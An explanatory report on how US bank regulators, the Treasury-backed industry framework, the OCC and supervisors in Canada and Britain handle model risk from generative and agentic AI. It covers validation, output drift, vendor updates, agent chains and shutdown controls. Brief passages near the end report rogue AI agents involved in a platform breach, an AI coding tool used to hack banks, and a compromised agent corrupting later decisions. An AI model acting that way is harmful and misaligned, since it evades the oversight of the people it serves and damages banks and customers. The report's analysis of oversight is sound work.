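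The bank still learns something definite from the test, using statistics no more unusual than the scorecard's. But someone must then decide whether 1,000 errors in a million is acceptable, which depends on what the errors are. Getting mortgage terms wrong a thousand times could lead to a lawsuit, whereas getting opening hours wrong that often would be a nuisance. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest calculating an expected loss by multiplying the share of each kind of answer by its cost and adding up the results. It would also help to know how often the bank's staff get the same questions wrong.

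Language models can also make forecasts, which looks more like a scorecard's work, but back-testing them raises a different problem. Validators back-test a forecasting model by comparing its forecasts for a past period with what happened, and a language model may have read about what happened during training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes two such exercises with Llama-3.3-70B in which part of the apparent skill was memory. One used transcripts of companies' earnings calls to predict their capital spending two quarters later. Signs of recall fell sharply for dates after December 2023, when the model's training data ended, and the statistical link between recall and the value of the forecasts was gone in the 2024 sample.

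The 2011 text already provided the remedy by defining back-testing as a comparison over a period "not used in model development." For a language model, that means dates after its training data ends. The principle still holds, but it is hard to apply because loan defaults may take a year or two to show up. A bank that moves to a new model every year has to restart the test each time, and may never complete a proper back-test of any model it is actually using. The 2011 text recommended early-warning measures for models with long forecast horizons, which would help, but the regulators were clear that these do not replace a back-test.

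### The same question twice

A language model may give different answers to the same input, while a scorecard always gives the same applicant the same score. People who think the old framework doesn't fit tend to cite this difference as a main reason.

In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM measured the problem on three financial tasks: answering questions from the annual filings of large US banks, writing structured summaries for clients, and turning plain questions into database queries. They ran five models a total of 480 times, with 16 runs per condition. With the temperature at zero, which should remove randomness, two small models gave identical outputs in every run. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the five, gave identical outputs only 12.5% of the time.

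That contrast rests on little data. With 16 runs per condition, 12.5% is two runs, and the 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 36%. Only one model of that size was tested, and one of the two models that scored perfectly was IBM's own. The measure is also strict. A single changed character counts as a different output, but an auditor who wants the right fee quoted may not care whether the sentence begins with "The" or "Your". The researchers cite work by Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the variation to how servers group requests together, which engineers can fix. So some of the variation comes from how companies run the models rather than from the models themselves.

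*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) offers a more useful set of measures for agents. It separately measures whether an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task, whether it takes the same steps each time, and whether it uses a similar amount of money and computing. A customer would care mostly about the outcome, but an auditor retracing how an agent came to refuse a loan would also care about the steps.

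Even perfect consistency can mislead. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) found that a system tested on real credit applications could be perfectly reproducible after it had lost the ability to tell one case from another. For example, an agent that refuses every applicant gives the same answer every time, but it can't help a lender choose between them. Validators of scorecards check how well the scores separate good borrowers from bad ones, and they would have to do the same for language models and agents.

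### Monitoring a model that somebody else can change

After launch, a bank monitors a scorecard for signs that it is becoming less reliable. Applicants may become younger or poorer than those in the original data, or loan officers may begin to override the score more often. The 2011 text devotes a whole section to monitoring because a scorecard's behaviour can't be fully predicted before launch. The June piece in American Banker therefore overstates the case when it says that a traditional credit model can be validated in advance because its behaviour "can be fully understood in advance".

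Researchers disagree about how far the old approach depended on models not changing. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that it largely assumes a validated model's outputs will stay stable between periodic reviews. Sharma (2026), writing from inside Citigroup, makes a similar point in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, arguing that an AI system's behaviour may change materially without a formal redevelopment that would prompt the bank to review it. But the 2011 text called for more frequent review where warranted, and for validation of every material change. That requirement covers a changing model well enough, as long as the bank knows the model has changed.

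A bank knows when its scorecard has changed. The 2011 guidance called for banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every alteration. When a bank rents a language model over the internet, the vendor can alter it, and *Recursive Governance* notes that such an update can make the bank's validation out of date without going through the bank's own change controls.

A small model update can change a lending decision. In Han's credit experiment, a routine refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold for a loan. An auditor who has only the new model cannot reproduce the old refusal or use the new model's explanation to account for it. Retraining a scorecard could also change the decision on a borderline applicant, but the bank would normally have the old scorecard on file. It cannot keep a copy of a model that runs on a vendor's servers. Banks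 can often pay for access to a fixed version, but Han argues that this does not preserve everything around the model that shaped the decision.

Monitoring therefore has to change more in practice than the other five requirements. An annual review is too slow. The bank needs a contractual right to notice of updates, a fixed set of test conversations to rerun after each update, and records of what the system did at the time. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a bank's claim that an agent is reliable has an expiry date, and a new model version, an added tool or wider access rights can make it expire early. Renewing the claim for the customer-service agent above would mean marking another 3,000 conversations, which is expensive if people do it and fairly cheap if software does.

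### Independent challenge and vendors' models

Challenge means that informed people who didn't build the model try to find what is wrong with it. The regulators said in 2011 that this requires incentives, competence and influence, meaning that the challengers gain nothing if the model passes, they understand it, and managers act on what they find. Incentives and influence depend on how a bank treats its staff, so replacing a scorecard with a language model changes neither.

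Competence is harder to ensure. The person who builds a scorecard can answer the validator's questions about it. A bank employee who builds a chatbot on a vendor's model knows the prompt and the data the chatbot draws on, but knows no more about the model itself than the validator does. If the bank uses another language model to mark the chatbot's answers, it has another model to check, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino say that the marking procedure needs its own validation.

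Human approval of an agent's actions may also be a weak safeguard. A bank may say that a person signs off each payment even though that person is clicking "approve" every four seconds. Hsu and colleagues would count the bank's claim as failed if the logs showed such reflexive approval. They also grade evidence by who produced it, from the bank's own assertion, through tests in the bank's own environment, to tests by a qualified outsider. Their scheme is still a proposal without results, but independent challenge can be applied to agents with little change.

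Banks were buying models they could not fully inspect long before ChatGPT. A bank that buys a scorecard may never see the code. Under the 2011 text, the bank was then supposed to rely more heavily on changing the inputs and comparing the results with other models. Both tests work on a language model because they need only its answers. The bank was also supposed to get evidence from the vendor about how it built and tested the product, but *Responsible Innovation* (2025) says that large AI suppliers typically reveal little about a model's inner workings or training data, and that financial firms are turning to continuous monitoring instead.

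So a bank can still test its own use of the model, but it cannot get the disclosure that the 2011 text expected. Its tests also cannot show what happens if many banks depend on the same model. Sharma warns that a few suppliers now serve much of the industry, so one flaw could cause trouble in many banks at once, however carefully each had checked its own system. The 2011 text asked banks to consider assumptions and data shared among their models, but each bank looked only at its own. Better validation inside each bank would not solve this, because someone would have to examine the banks together.

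### When agents pass work to one another

An agent that handles a loan application might fetch a credit report, check an income, compare both with the bank's policy and fill in a form. Suppose it takes twenty steps in all and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one application in five would contain a mistake even though every step did very well in testing.

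For the whole chain to reach 99%, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. By the rule of three, a bank would need around 6,000 tests of each step without a failure to show this rate with 95% confidence. The bank would do better to test applications from beginning to end.

Real steps are not independent. A later step may catch an earlier mistake, as the model did when it corrected its own "High risk" to medium. Steps may also fail together because they share a misunderstanding. In that case, more than 82% of applications would be free of errors, but the rest would contain several errors that agree with each other, which a reviewer would be less likely to notice.

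The other opinion piece in American Banker applies this worry to groups of agents, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and a flawed decision is passed on. It cites a figure from the company Galileo AI, which found that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. The concern is reasonable, but the figure is not a guide to ordinary mistakes, because a compromised agent is a much worse case than one that occasionally errs. Hsu and colleagues add that on a shared platform, one bad entry in the tool catalogue would affect every agent at once, and a check on any single agent would miss it.

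In their 2011 guidance, the regulators did ask banks to evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs. But they had in mind connections that a person designs and can draw on a chart. When agents choose at run time which tools to use and which other agents to consult, the bank cannot list every path in advance, though it can restrict the paths by blocking some actions in software and requiring approval before money moves. Agents therefore require more changes to the framework than a chatbot that only answers questions, which is a better reason to treat agents separately than to exclude all generative AI.

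### How much of the misfit argument survives

Those who would have kept AI in scope can point out that the 2011 text was a set of principles, not a fixed list of tests. It said that the nature of testing "will depend on the type of model", and that not every test would be effective or feasible in every case. On this reading, it is true that nobody can validate a language model in the traditional way, but this is irrelevant because the text didn't require traditional validation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes a similarly broad view, treating model risk management as a discipline for any institution that delegates important decisions to models and has to bear the consequences of their errors.

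Banks turned the guidance's principles into checklists, and examiners asked for the paperwork. A validator using a form made for scorecards may now delay a chatbot for months over items that don't apply to it. The June piece in American Banker adds that the delay carries its own risk if the tool would have defended the bank against attackers. This is a fair complaint about how people used the guidance, but regulators could have addressed it by telling examiners which items to skip.

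Harker, the former Philadelphia Fed president, also favors using existing tools. He wrote in September that examiners have some usable ones for overseeing banks' AI, and that seems about right. On the evidence here, examiners could ask a bank today for a list of its AI uses, results from repeated runs and graded conversations, proof that someone independent had reviewed those results, and its plan for when the vendor updates the model. Bank supervisors in Canada, Britain and Singapore kept generative AI in scope, so there is precedent for this approach.

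The misfit argument holds in a few places. A validator cannot review a language model's theory or training data as if it were a scorecard. A bank cannot monitor changes that a vendor doesn't disclose, or map in advance every path that an agent with broad freedom might take. No bank can see on its own how much of the industry relies on the same model. These problems call, in turn, for other tests, better contracts, limits on what agents may do, and a supervisor who looks across firms. They are not reasons to drop the inventory, the marked tests or the independent challenge. The research so far is limited. The samples are small, the models are mostly small or cheap, and several proposals have not yet been tried at a working bank. The research does show that validators can learn useful things about a language model before customers do, but not yet how much testing is enough for an agent that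 can move money.

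## Who filled the gap in US banking

When the three federal agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their model guidance in April 2026, banks already had a long list of controls for such systems, much of it written by the industry. The Treasury Department had published the list on 19 February as the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, together with a glossary of AI terms. In *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the department said it hoped for "quicker and more widespread adoption" of AI in finance. The framework came before the April guidance and was not written to fill the gap it left, but it was the most detailed resource available when banks looked for one.

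### An industry framework with the Treasury's backing

A partnership called the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group produced both documents. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, two older bodies led it: an industry council of more than 70 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard, and a committee of 18 federal and state regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, co-wrote the framework. The accounting firm KPMG also contributed. According to its *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), more than 100 financial entities were involved, from credit unions to multinational banks.

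The industry council's vice chair, Heather Hogsett, works for the Bank Policy Institute, the trade group that had called for the repeal of the 2011 model guidance. A bank can reasonably object to a framework that examiners apply to it and still help write one that it may use as it likes. Regulators also took part, but this did not commit them to enforcing anything. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* describes the aim as "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements".

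The financial framework builds on an earlier one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST released it in January 2023 for voluntary use and kept it general enough to suit any industry. It has four functions: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (work out what a system does and whom it could affect), Measure (test it) and Manage (act on the results). NIST divides each function into categories, and those into subcategories. The financial framework adds a fourth level. Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* describes this level as concrete control objectives, with sample controls and the evidence a bank might show for them.

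In KPMG's example, NIST's Govern function has a category for policies and processes, which includes a subcategory on understanding and documenting the legal requirements that apply to AI. NIST's text stops there. The new control objective below it is for a firm to identify the relevant laws, regulations and contracts, build them into its AI policies and keep checking for changes. A reference guide offers five sample controls for each objective and four examples of good evidence. This is more concrete than NIST's version, but a well-run bank would keep track of the law anyway.

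There are 230 of these objectives: 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. They cover much of what validators and examiners would want from a bank that uses language models. American Banker lists a central inventory of AI systems, standards for the origin of data, checks on suppliers, defined roles for human oversight, and a way to shut down a system that performs inconsistently.

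A bank first fills in a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. The number of objectives it takes on rises with the stage, from 21 to 126, then 193, and finally all 230, according to Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

The jump from 21 control objectives in the first stage to 126 in the second could be a problem for small banks. KPMG describes a first-stage bank as having no modern AI and a second-stage bank as using AI for non-critical internal tasks. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) quotes an adviser who says community banks are "just getting their feet wet" with tools like Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT that summarise emails and draft documents. A bank like that seems to belong in the second stage, where 126 control objectives would apply to its use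 of an office assistant. Most banks had refused to classify the same assistant as a model under the 2011 guidance. Small banks are free to choose among the objectives and will presumably adopt only those that make sense for them.

The framework is voluntary, as Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) correctly notes, but some commentary describes it as binding. American Banker writes that it is "explicitly mandating" shutdown mechanisms, and Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, refers to "required control objectives". Firms that sell help with a framework have some interest in making it sound compulsory, and KPMG's guide includes a page on its own services. Banks may still end up treating it as compulsory. In *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), ZwillGen calls the framework "soft law" and expects it to come up in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations,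 even where no regulator has formally adopted it.

The Treasury-backed framework draws partly on SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk that the agencies withdrew two months after the framework's release. A bank that follows the framework may therefore apply ideas from the withdrawn guidance to systems that the new guidance leaves out.

The Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, took part throughout the drafting. Anjelica Dortch, one of its vice presidents, told Kuehner-Hebert that the framework helps banks ask their suppliers how they trained a model, on what data, and how old the data is. These are the right questions, but a small bank may not get answers, because the large AI suppliers disclose little to anyone.

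The Cyber Risk Institute has also written to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the world's financial system, asking it to cite the framework in its report on sound AI practices. If the board agrees, a voluntary document written by American banks and their advisers will become a reference for supervisors elsewhere. In the same letter, the institute asks supervisors to accept testing, monitoring and documentation when nobody can explain exactly how a model reached its answer. The request is sensible, but the firms behind it have an interest in the outcome because they would have to provide the explanations. The institute also concedes that each firm's own practices may not address the risk of many firms depending on the same few models, and it wants regulators to treat that risk as a problem for the whole system.

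### Examiners start asking questions

The federal agencies kept looking at banks' AI after April. In May the OCC warned in its regular report on risks in the banking system that AI was "significantly transforming" the threat from cyberattacks. The law firm Goodwin read the report as a sign that guidance on governing AI was coming (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026).

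By June, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks detailed questions about AI. Reuters reported this from unnamed sources, and PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) summarises the report. The examiners asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards. They also asked about contingency plans. The sources said the questions were only meant to help the regulators understand how banks use AI.

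So two of the three agencies were examining the technology within two months of excluding it. They could do so because examiners' authority to look at a bank's risks has never depended on the model guidance. Such examinations were not new. In a May 2025 report on AI in finance, GAO, the congressional audit office, found that regulators mainly oversee AI through existing laws, guidance and risk-based examinations. Some told GAO they had already carried out examinations focused on AI.

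An examiner's question can change what a bank does even if the examiner only wants to learn. A bank that has to admit in June that it can't switch off an AI system will probably want a better answer by the next visit. But the regulators had published nothing on what a good answer would be for these systems. Banks had to guess whether they needed to be able to stop a system within a minute or within a day, and whether a person should be able to do it at the weekend.

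The question about shutting systems down concerned an area where banks were weak. Two days before the Reuters report, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) described a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. The study found that most banks were unprepared to stop or report an AI model that went wrong. The Treasury-backed framework had recommended a shutdown mechanism in February, so banks had not yet widely adopted at least that part of it.

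### The states, the attorneys general and Congress

State regulators went further than the federal agencies had by September, when the state bank supervisors' umbrella group published a playbook for examining AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the playbook contains questions for examiners to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk, all of them optional.

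State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, though most of the very largest lenders are national banks under the OCC. The states' playbook could matter because it supplies questions for banks that the federal guidance from April would mostly not have covered anyway. That guidance has a $30 billion threshold, so a typical state-chartered bank would have been outside it even without the footnote on AI.

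Eight days later, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. According to Pape, the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and the attorneys general wanted the opposite. Attorneys general enforce state law in court and do not inspect banks, so they have good reason to look to Congress. A statute would bind every bank, unlike guidance or a playbook. But it would also be much harder to revise when the technology changed, and the agencies had given rapid change as their reason for the exclusion.

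In October, Reuters reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI models more pointedly than in June (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026: *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). The regulators asked whether banks used technology developed in China, whether they used AI agents to defend against cyberattacks, and whether they could control systems that act with growing independence.

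Some of the people who spoke to Reuters feared that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine financial stability. As examples, the article reports that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to the security company CrowdStrike, and that rogue AI agents developed by OpenAI were involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. These dangers are serious, but better validation of a bank's own chatbot would do little to stop either of them, or the danger behind the Mythos warning in April.

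Late that month Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank and to escalate that criticism. She argued that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

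Warren's complaint matters beyond cybersecurity. The law firm Davis Polk describes the agencies' power to act on illegal, unsafe or unsound practices as a "backstop" to the April guidance. For generative AI, regulators have to rely mostly on that power, because the guidance's principles do not apply. If examiners need a stronger case before they can criticise a bank, they will be less able to act when a bank uses AI carelessly but has not yet hurt anyone. The regulators would answer that examiners used to criticise banks over paperwork, and the banks' own 2025 letters give that some support.

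### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, which comes closest to filling the gap the agencies left in April. It contains a framework for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence" (SI), the term that replaced AI in government usage under September's Executive Order 14434. The OCC defines SI as whatever the law previously called artificial intelligence, plus "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies". Examiners can't inspect a technology's promise, so in practice the framework is about AI. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

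According to a footnote, the model principles in the April guidance apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". The OCC therefore wrote the framework largely for the systems that the agencies had excluded from that guidance.

In April the agencies left these systems out because they were novel and rapidly evolving. In November the OCC used almost the same words as a reason to call the framework a "living document" and update it regularly. Regular updates are a better response to a fast-moving technology, and the agencies could have chosen them in April.

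The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. Two components, human involvement and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

| Pillar | Subject | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if it gets something wrong | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | How the bank prevents wrong or unauthorised actions | Human involvement; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
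| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human involvement; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge |

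Suppose a bank wants an agent that refunds disputed card charges. Based on Morrison Foerster's summary, an examiner might first look for a document stating what the agent is and is not meant to do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person should step in or suspend it. The examiner could then ask how closely people supervise it. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each refund before it goes out, from one "on the loop", who watches the agent at work and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. If the agent issues 400 refunds a minute, a person watching it probably does not have that ability.

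Monitoring may cover the agent's average performance and also rare events that could do material harm, which is useful because an agent with an excellent average can still empty one customer's account. For an agent with this much freedom, the bank may also test how it would suspend the agent, continue the work manually and correct mistakes.

Under the OCC's approach, operational resilience may also extend to outside agents that use a bank's channels, such as a customer's own assistant logging in to pay bills. Dortch told Kuehner-Hebert that bankers have to assume customers are already giving such agents their credentials. She would let an agent move $100 a month into a savings account but not change the customer's address or password. Even without an exclusion, the model guidance would not cover these agents, because it is about models that a bank itself uses.

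### Rating a use by what it could do

Under the November framework, a bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, how much authority the system has, and how closely people oversee it. The technology's sophistication matters less. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data is, and how many other systems depend on the result.

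Suppose the refund agent can refund up to $50 and a clerk approves each payment. The worst likely outcome is a modest loss that the bank can recover. If the same software could send $50,000 abroad without approval, one mistake could cause a large, permanent loss. The bank would have good reason to impose much stronger controls in the second case, and the OCC writes that control intensity "could increase" with the consequences of failure.

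The Treasury-backed framework scales its controls mostly by how far a bank as a whole has adopted AI. The OCC's approach looks more closely at individual uses, because a bank can have a hundred harmless uses and one dangerous one that needs attention.

It also makes the April exclusion look worse. The line the agencies drew around agentic AI does separate more autonomous systems from less autonomous ones, but it leaves the more autonomous ones with fewer stated principles. That is hard to defend as a judgment about risk, though one can defend it as a temporary measure while the OCC worked out what to write.

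### The model-risk principles return

One of the sixteen components is "Model Risk Management Extensions". In Morrison Foerster's summary, certain model-risk principles may be instructive for how a bank develops, uses, validates, governs and monitors these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the possible consequences, how quickly the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and how much it depends on suppliers.

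In April, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI. Seven months later, the OCC seems to have answered that most of them should, with adjustments. The five activities just listed cover nearly everything in the 2011 guidance. Critics of the old framework give the same reasons for abandoning it that the OCC gives for changing how often a bank tests and who does the testing. This is evidence against the strong version of the misfit argument, that the old principles are useless for language models. It is weaker evidence than a formal decision would be, because the phrase "may be instructive" commits the OCC to very little.

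Governance, testing and independent challenge also return under their own headings. Governance can rely on a complete inventory and on someone with the authority to approve a system at important points in its life. The OCC does not set a number of trials or an acceptable error rate for testing. The appropriate range, rigour and frequency of testing may depend on how much the use matters, so a bank's validation team would still have to work out its own figures.

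The OCC uses "may" and "could" throughout its framework to avoid giving banks orders. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) repeats the disclaimers that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to use it even to assess themselves. Examiners should look at how AI adds to existing risks, such as credit or compliance risk, rather than treat it as a separate category. Banks do not have to define a separate "risk appetite" for AI, meaning how much risk from AI the board will accept, though Morrison Foerster notes that the board and senior management "may" establish one.

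### Whether a list of examiners' questions closes the gap

A gap exists wherever no body has stated specific expectations for a use of AI, and the OCC has said explicitly that its framework contains none. By that literal definition, the gap is as wide as it was in April.

Most banks will probably pay attention to the framework even though it is non-binding. The 2011 guidance was non-binding too, and banks built whole departments around it. In a client alert, Morrison Foerster repeats the disclaimers but tells clients that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider.

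But the comparison with 2011 is imperfect. Banks took the old guidance seriously largely because examiners could criticise them for falling short of it. If a bank now tells an examiner that it can't suspend its payments agent, the examiner can't cite the framework as a standard the bank has failed. To object formally, the examiner would need to argue that the arrangement is unsafe or unsound, or that it breaks some law. That argument should be winnable for an agent that moves large sums, but it is much harder to make for a chatbot that misstates an overdraft fee to one customer in a thousand, and the newer limits on supervisory criticism make it harder still.

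Banks also benefit less from the arrangement than they could. A bank that works through all sixteen components cannot be sure its examiner will be satisfied, because the OCC has not said what it would consider satisfactory. In 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association asked for new statements specific to AI. The OCC has now, in a sense, issued one, but addressed it to someone else.

There are decent reasons to keep the document informal. Banks complained for years that examiners turned principles into checklists, and if examiners could fail a bank on the sixteen components, it would soon be completing paperwork for each one. An informal document is also easier to correct. But the OCC could have had both advantages by addressing non-binding principles to banks, as the April guidance does for ordinary models.

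On balance, the framework narrows the gap for banks that the OCC supervises, especially for agents with real authority over money. Those banks now know what an examiner is likely to ask, but not what answer would be good enough.

### The other agencies and the credit unions

Only the OCC's examiners work from the November framework. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC supervise state-chartered banks alongside the states, so two banks with the same chatbot may face different questions depending on their charters. Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve questioned banks in June and again in October. The FDIC joined in the April guidance and sits on the regulators' committee behind the Treasury-backed framework.

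All three agencies had also said in April that they planned a request for information on banks' use of AI. In mid-June PYMNTS was still quoting this as a plan. The request would only gather information, so it would not tell a bank how to test a chatbot, but it would be the first step towards something all three agencies might sign. Davis Polk took the April text to mean that principles for AI would follow in later guidance. The OCC's framework can't be that guidance, because it comes from one agency and sets no expectations for banks. The OCC plans to revise the framework in response to feedback.

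The April guidance never covered credit unions, which are lenders owned by their customers. Their federal supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration, did not issue it. In its 2025 report, GAO found that the administration's own guidance on model risk was limited in scope and detail, and recommended that it cover a wider range of models. GAO also noted that the administration lacks the authority to examine credit unions' technology suppliers, and asked Congress to consider granting it. This arguably leaves credit unions in a worse position than banks, because a small credit union is likely to buy its AI from a supplier that its regulator cannot examine. Credit unions can use the Treasury-backed framework, and some helped write it, but it gives their supervisor no new powers.

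### Evidence of harm or of changed behaviour

So far, no good public evidence shows that the April exclusion has harmed a bank or a customer. The attorneys general and Warren warned about what AI could do. In the South Korean hack, attackers used AI, which is a different problem from a bank relying on its own faulty model.

This is weak reassurance, because less than eight months have passed since April. If a bank's assistant gives customers wrong information about fees, some will complain, most won't notice, and a pattern may take a year or more to emerge. Even then, it would be difficult to prove that the bank would have caught the fault under the old guidance, because most banks were not validating such assistants anyway.

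The evidence on how banks behave is also thin. The Wolters Kluwer study indicates that most were badly prepared in June, but it can't show whether April made things better or worse because it has no earlier figure for comparison. Kuehner-Hebert cites another survey, of 950 business leaders about AI, by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Bankers were among the least confident in their controls. Of the organisations that had fully integrated AI, 58% reported that it had raised their revenue, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. An adviser at Grant Thornton links faster growth at financial institutions to strong governance, but the causation could easily run the other way, since institutions making money from AI can afford more people to oversee it.

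The best evidence would be the banks' own records of how many generative systems their validators reviewed, and how many launches they stopped, in the year before April and the year after. Banks rarely publish such figures, and examiners' findings are confidential. If banks had begun to test less, their supervisors would probably know well before the public.

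## Bank supervisors that kept generative AI in scope: Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

US banks now have some idea what OCC examiners may ask about a chatbot, but no federal supervisor has told them what it expects. Supervisors in Canada, Britain and Singapore have published expectations addressed to banks that cover generative AI. Only the British expectations apply today. Canada's take effect in May 2027 and Singapore's in October 2027.

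The Canadian, British and Singaporean texts are all guidance, as the American one is. But the US agencies promised in April that non-compliance alone will bring no criticism, and the other supervisors have made no such promise. In Singapore, for example, breaching a guideline is not an offence, but how well a firm observes it can affect how risky the supervisor considers the firm. American banks treated their own guidance in much the same way between 2011 and 2026.

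### Canada: everything that turns inputs into results

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers. Its 2017 guideline on models applied only to deposit-takers and, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, only to models that generate quantitative estimates. Under that guideline, a Canadian bank could have argued, as most American banks did, that an AI office assistant was not a model.

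That argument fails under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which the regulator finalised in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline now defines a model as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that "processes input data to generate results", and a letter to a customer is such a result. The main text never mentions generative or agentic AI by name, but the definition is broad enough to cover both. An agent's autonomy counts towards its risk rating, and banks should allow for it when they monitor the model.

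When banks objected to the breadth of this definition, OSFI replied in the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23* that it had kept the definition "intentionally broad". Firms also asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of ChatGPT, such as summarising documents or writing marketing emails, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI gave no list of exempt uses and told them to rate each use themselves. When they asked how its expectations for generative AI differed from those for traditional models, OSFI answered that its principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling", the opposite of what the US agencies decided seven months later.

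Validating every model under so wide a definition would be unworkable, so the guideline has banks sort models by risk. A bank surveys its departments for models and decides which carry more than negligible risk. Those go into the inventory and must meet the guideline's full requirements. For the rest, the bank approves and tracks an exemption and keeps a short record with little more than a name, an owner and a risk rating.

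A Canadian bank may therefore leave Copilot unvalidated, but someone has to make and record that decision. If the bank later connects the assistant to customers' accounts, the change of use should trigger a new rating, and the assistant has an owner responsible for doing it. This seems a simple way to catch a tool that starts out harmless but later becomes risky.

For a model above the threshold, the rating determines how often and how deeply independent reviewers examine it, who may approve it, and how closely the bank watches it afterwards. OSFI lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards in place or can justify the use. A bank could therefore approve a language model even though no validator can fully review its design.

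OSFI may not think this is enough. *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported on 7 October 2026 that OSFI was considering new minimum standards for banks because of frontier models and autonomous agents. The next day, OSFI (2026) released an update to its risk outlook focused on frontier AI. According to *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (The Canadian Press, 2026), such AI can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, and institutions need stronger governance, controls and testing as it advances. OSFI is considering more rules before its last ones have taken effect, so it presumably has some doubt about how well general principles handle agents. That gives some support to Americans who want agents treated separately, though OSFI would be adding to a framework that already covers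 agents.

### Britain: a definition that allows for words

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles as Supervisory Statement SS1/23 in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared. They took effect in May 2024.

The PRA borrowed much of its definition of a model from the American guidance of 2011, including the requirement for a quantitative method, but added that the output may be qualitative. A language model uses a quantitative method, since it calculates the probability of each next word, so the natural reading is that it counts as a model even when it produces only prose. The addition avoids most of the argument that American banks had about whether a chatbot makes "quantitative estimates".

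The PRA's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and dealing with a model's weaknesses. The PRA wrote no separate principle for AI and dealt with it mostly through model classification. A bank may count a model as more complex if it is hard to explain or uses unstructured data such as text. Each bank also makes a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and British regulators can hold that manager personally accountable.

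Despite its broad definition, the statement applies only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Most small banks lack that permission, and the statement does not apply to the British branches of foreign banks. Like the $30 billion threshold in the United States, these limits exclude many lenders regardless of the software they use.

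In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It recommended AI-specific stress tests and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers should understand about it.

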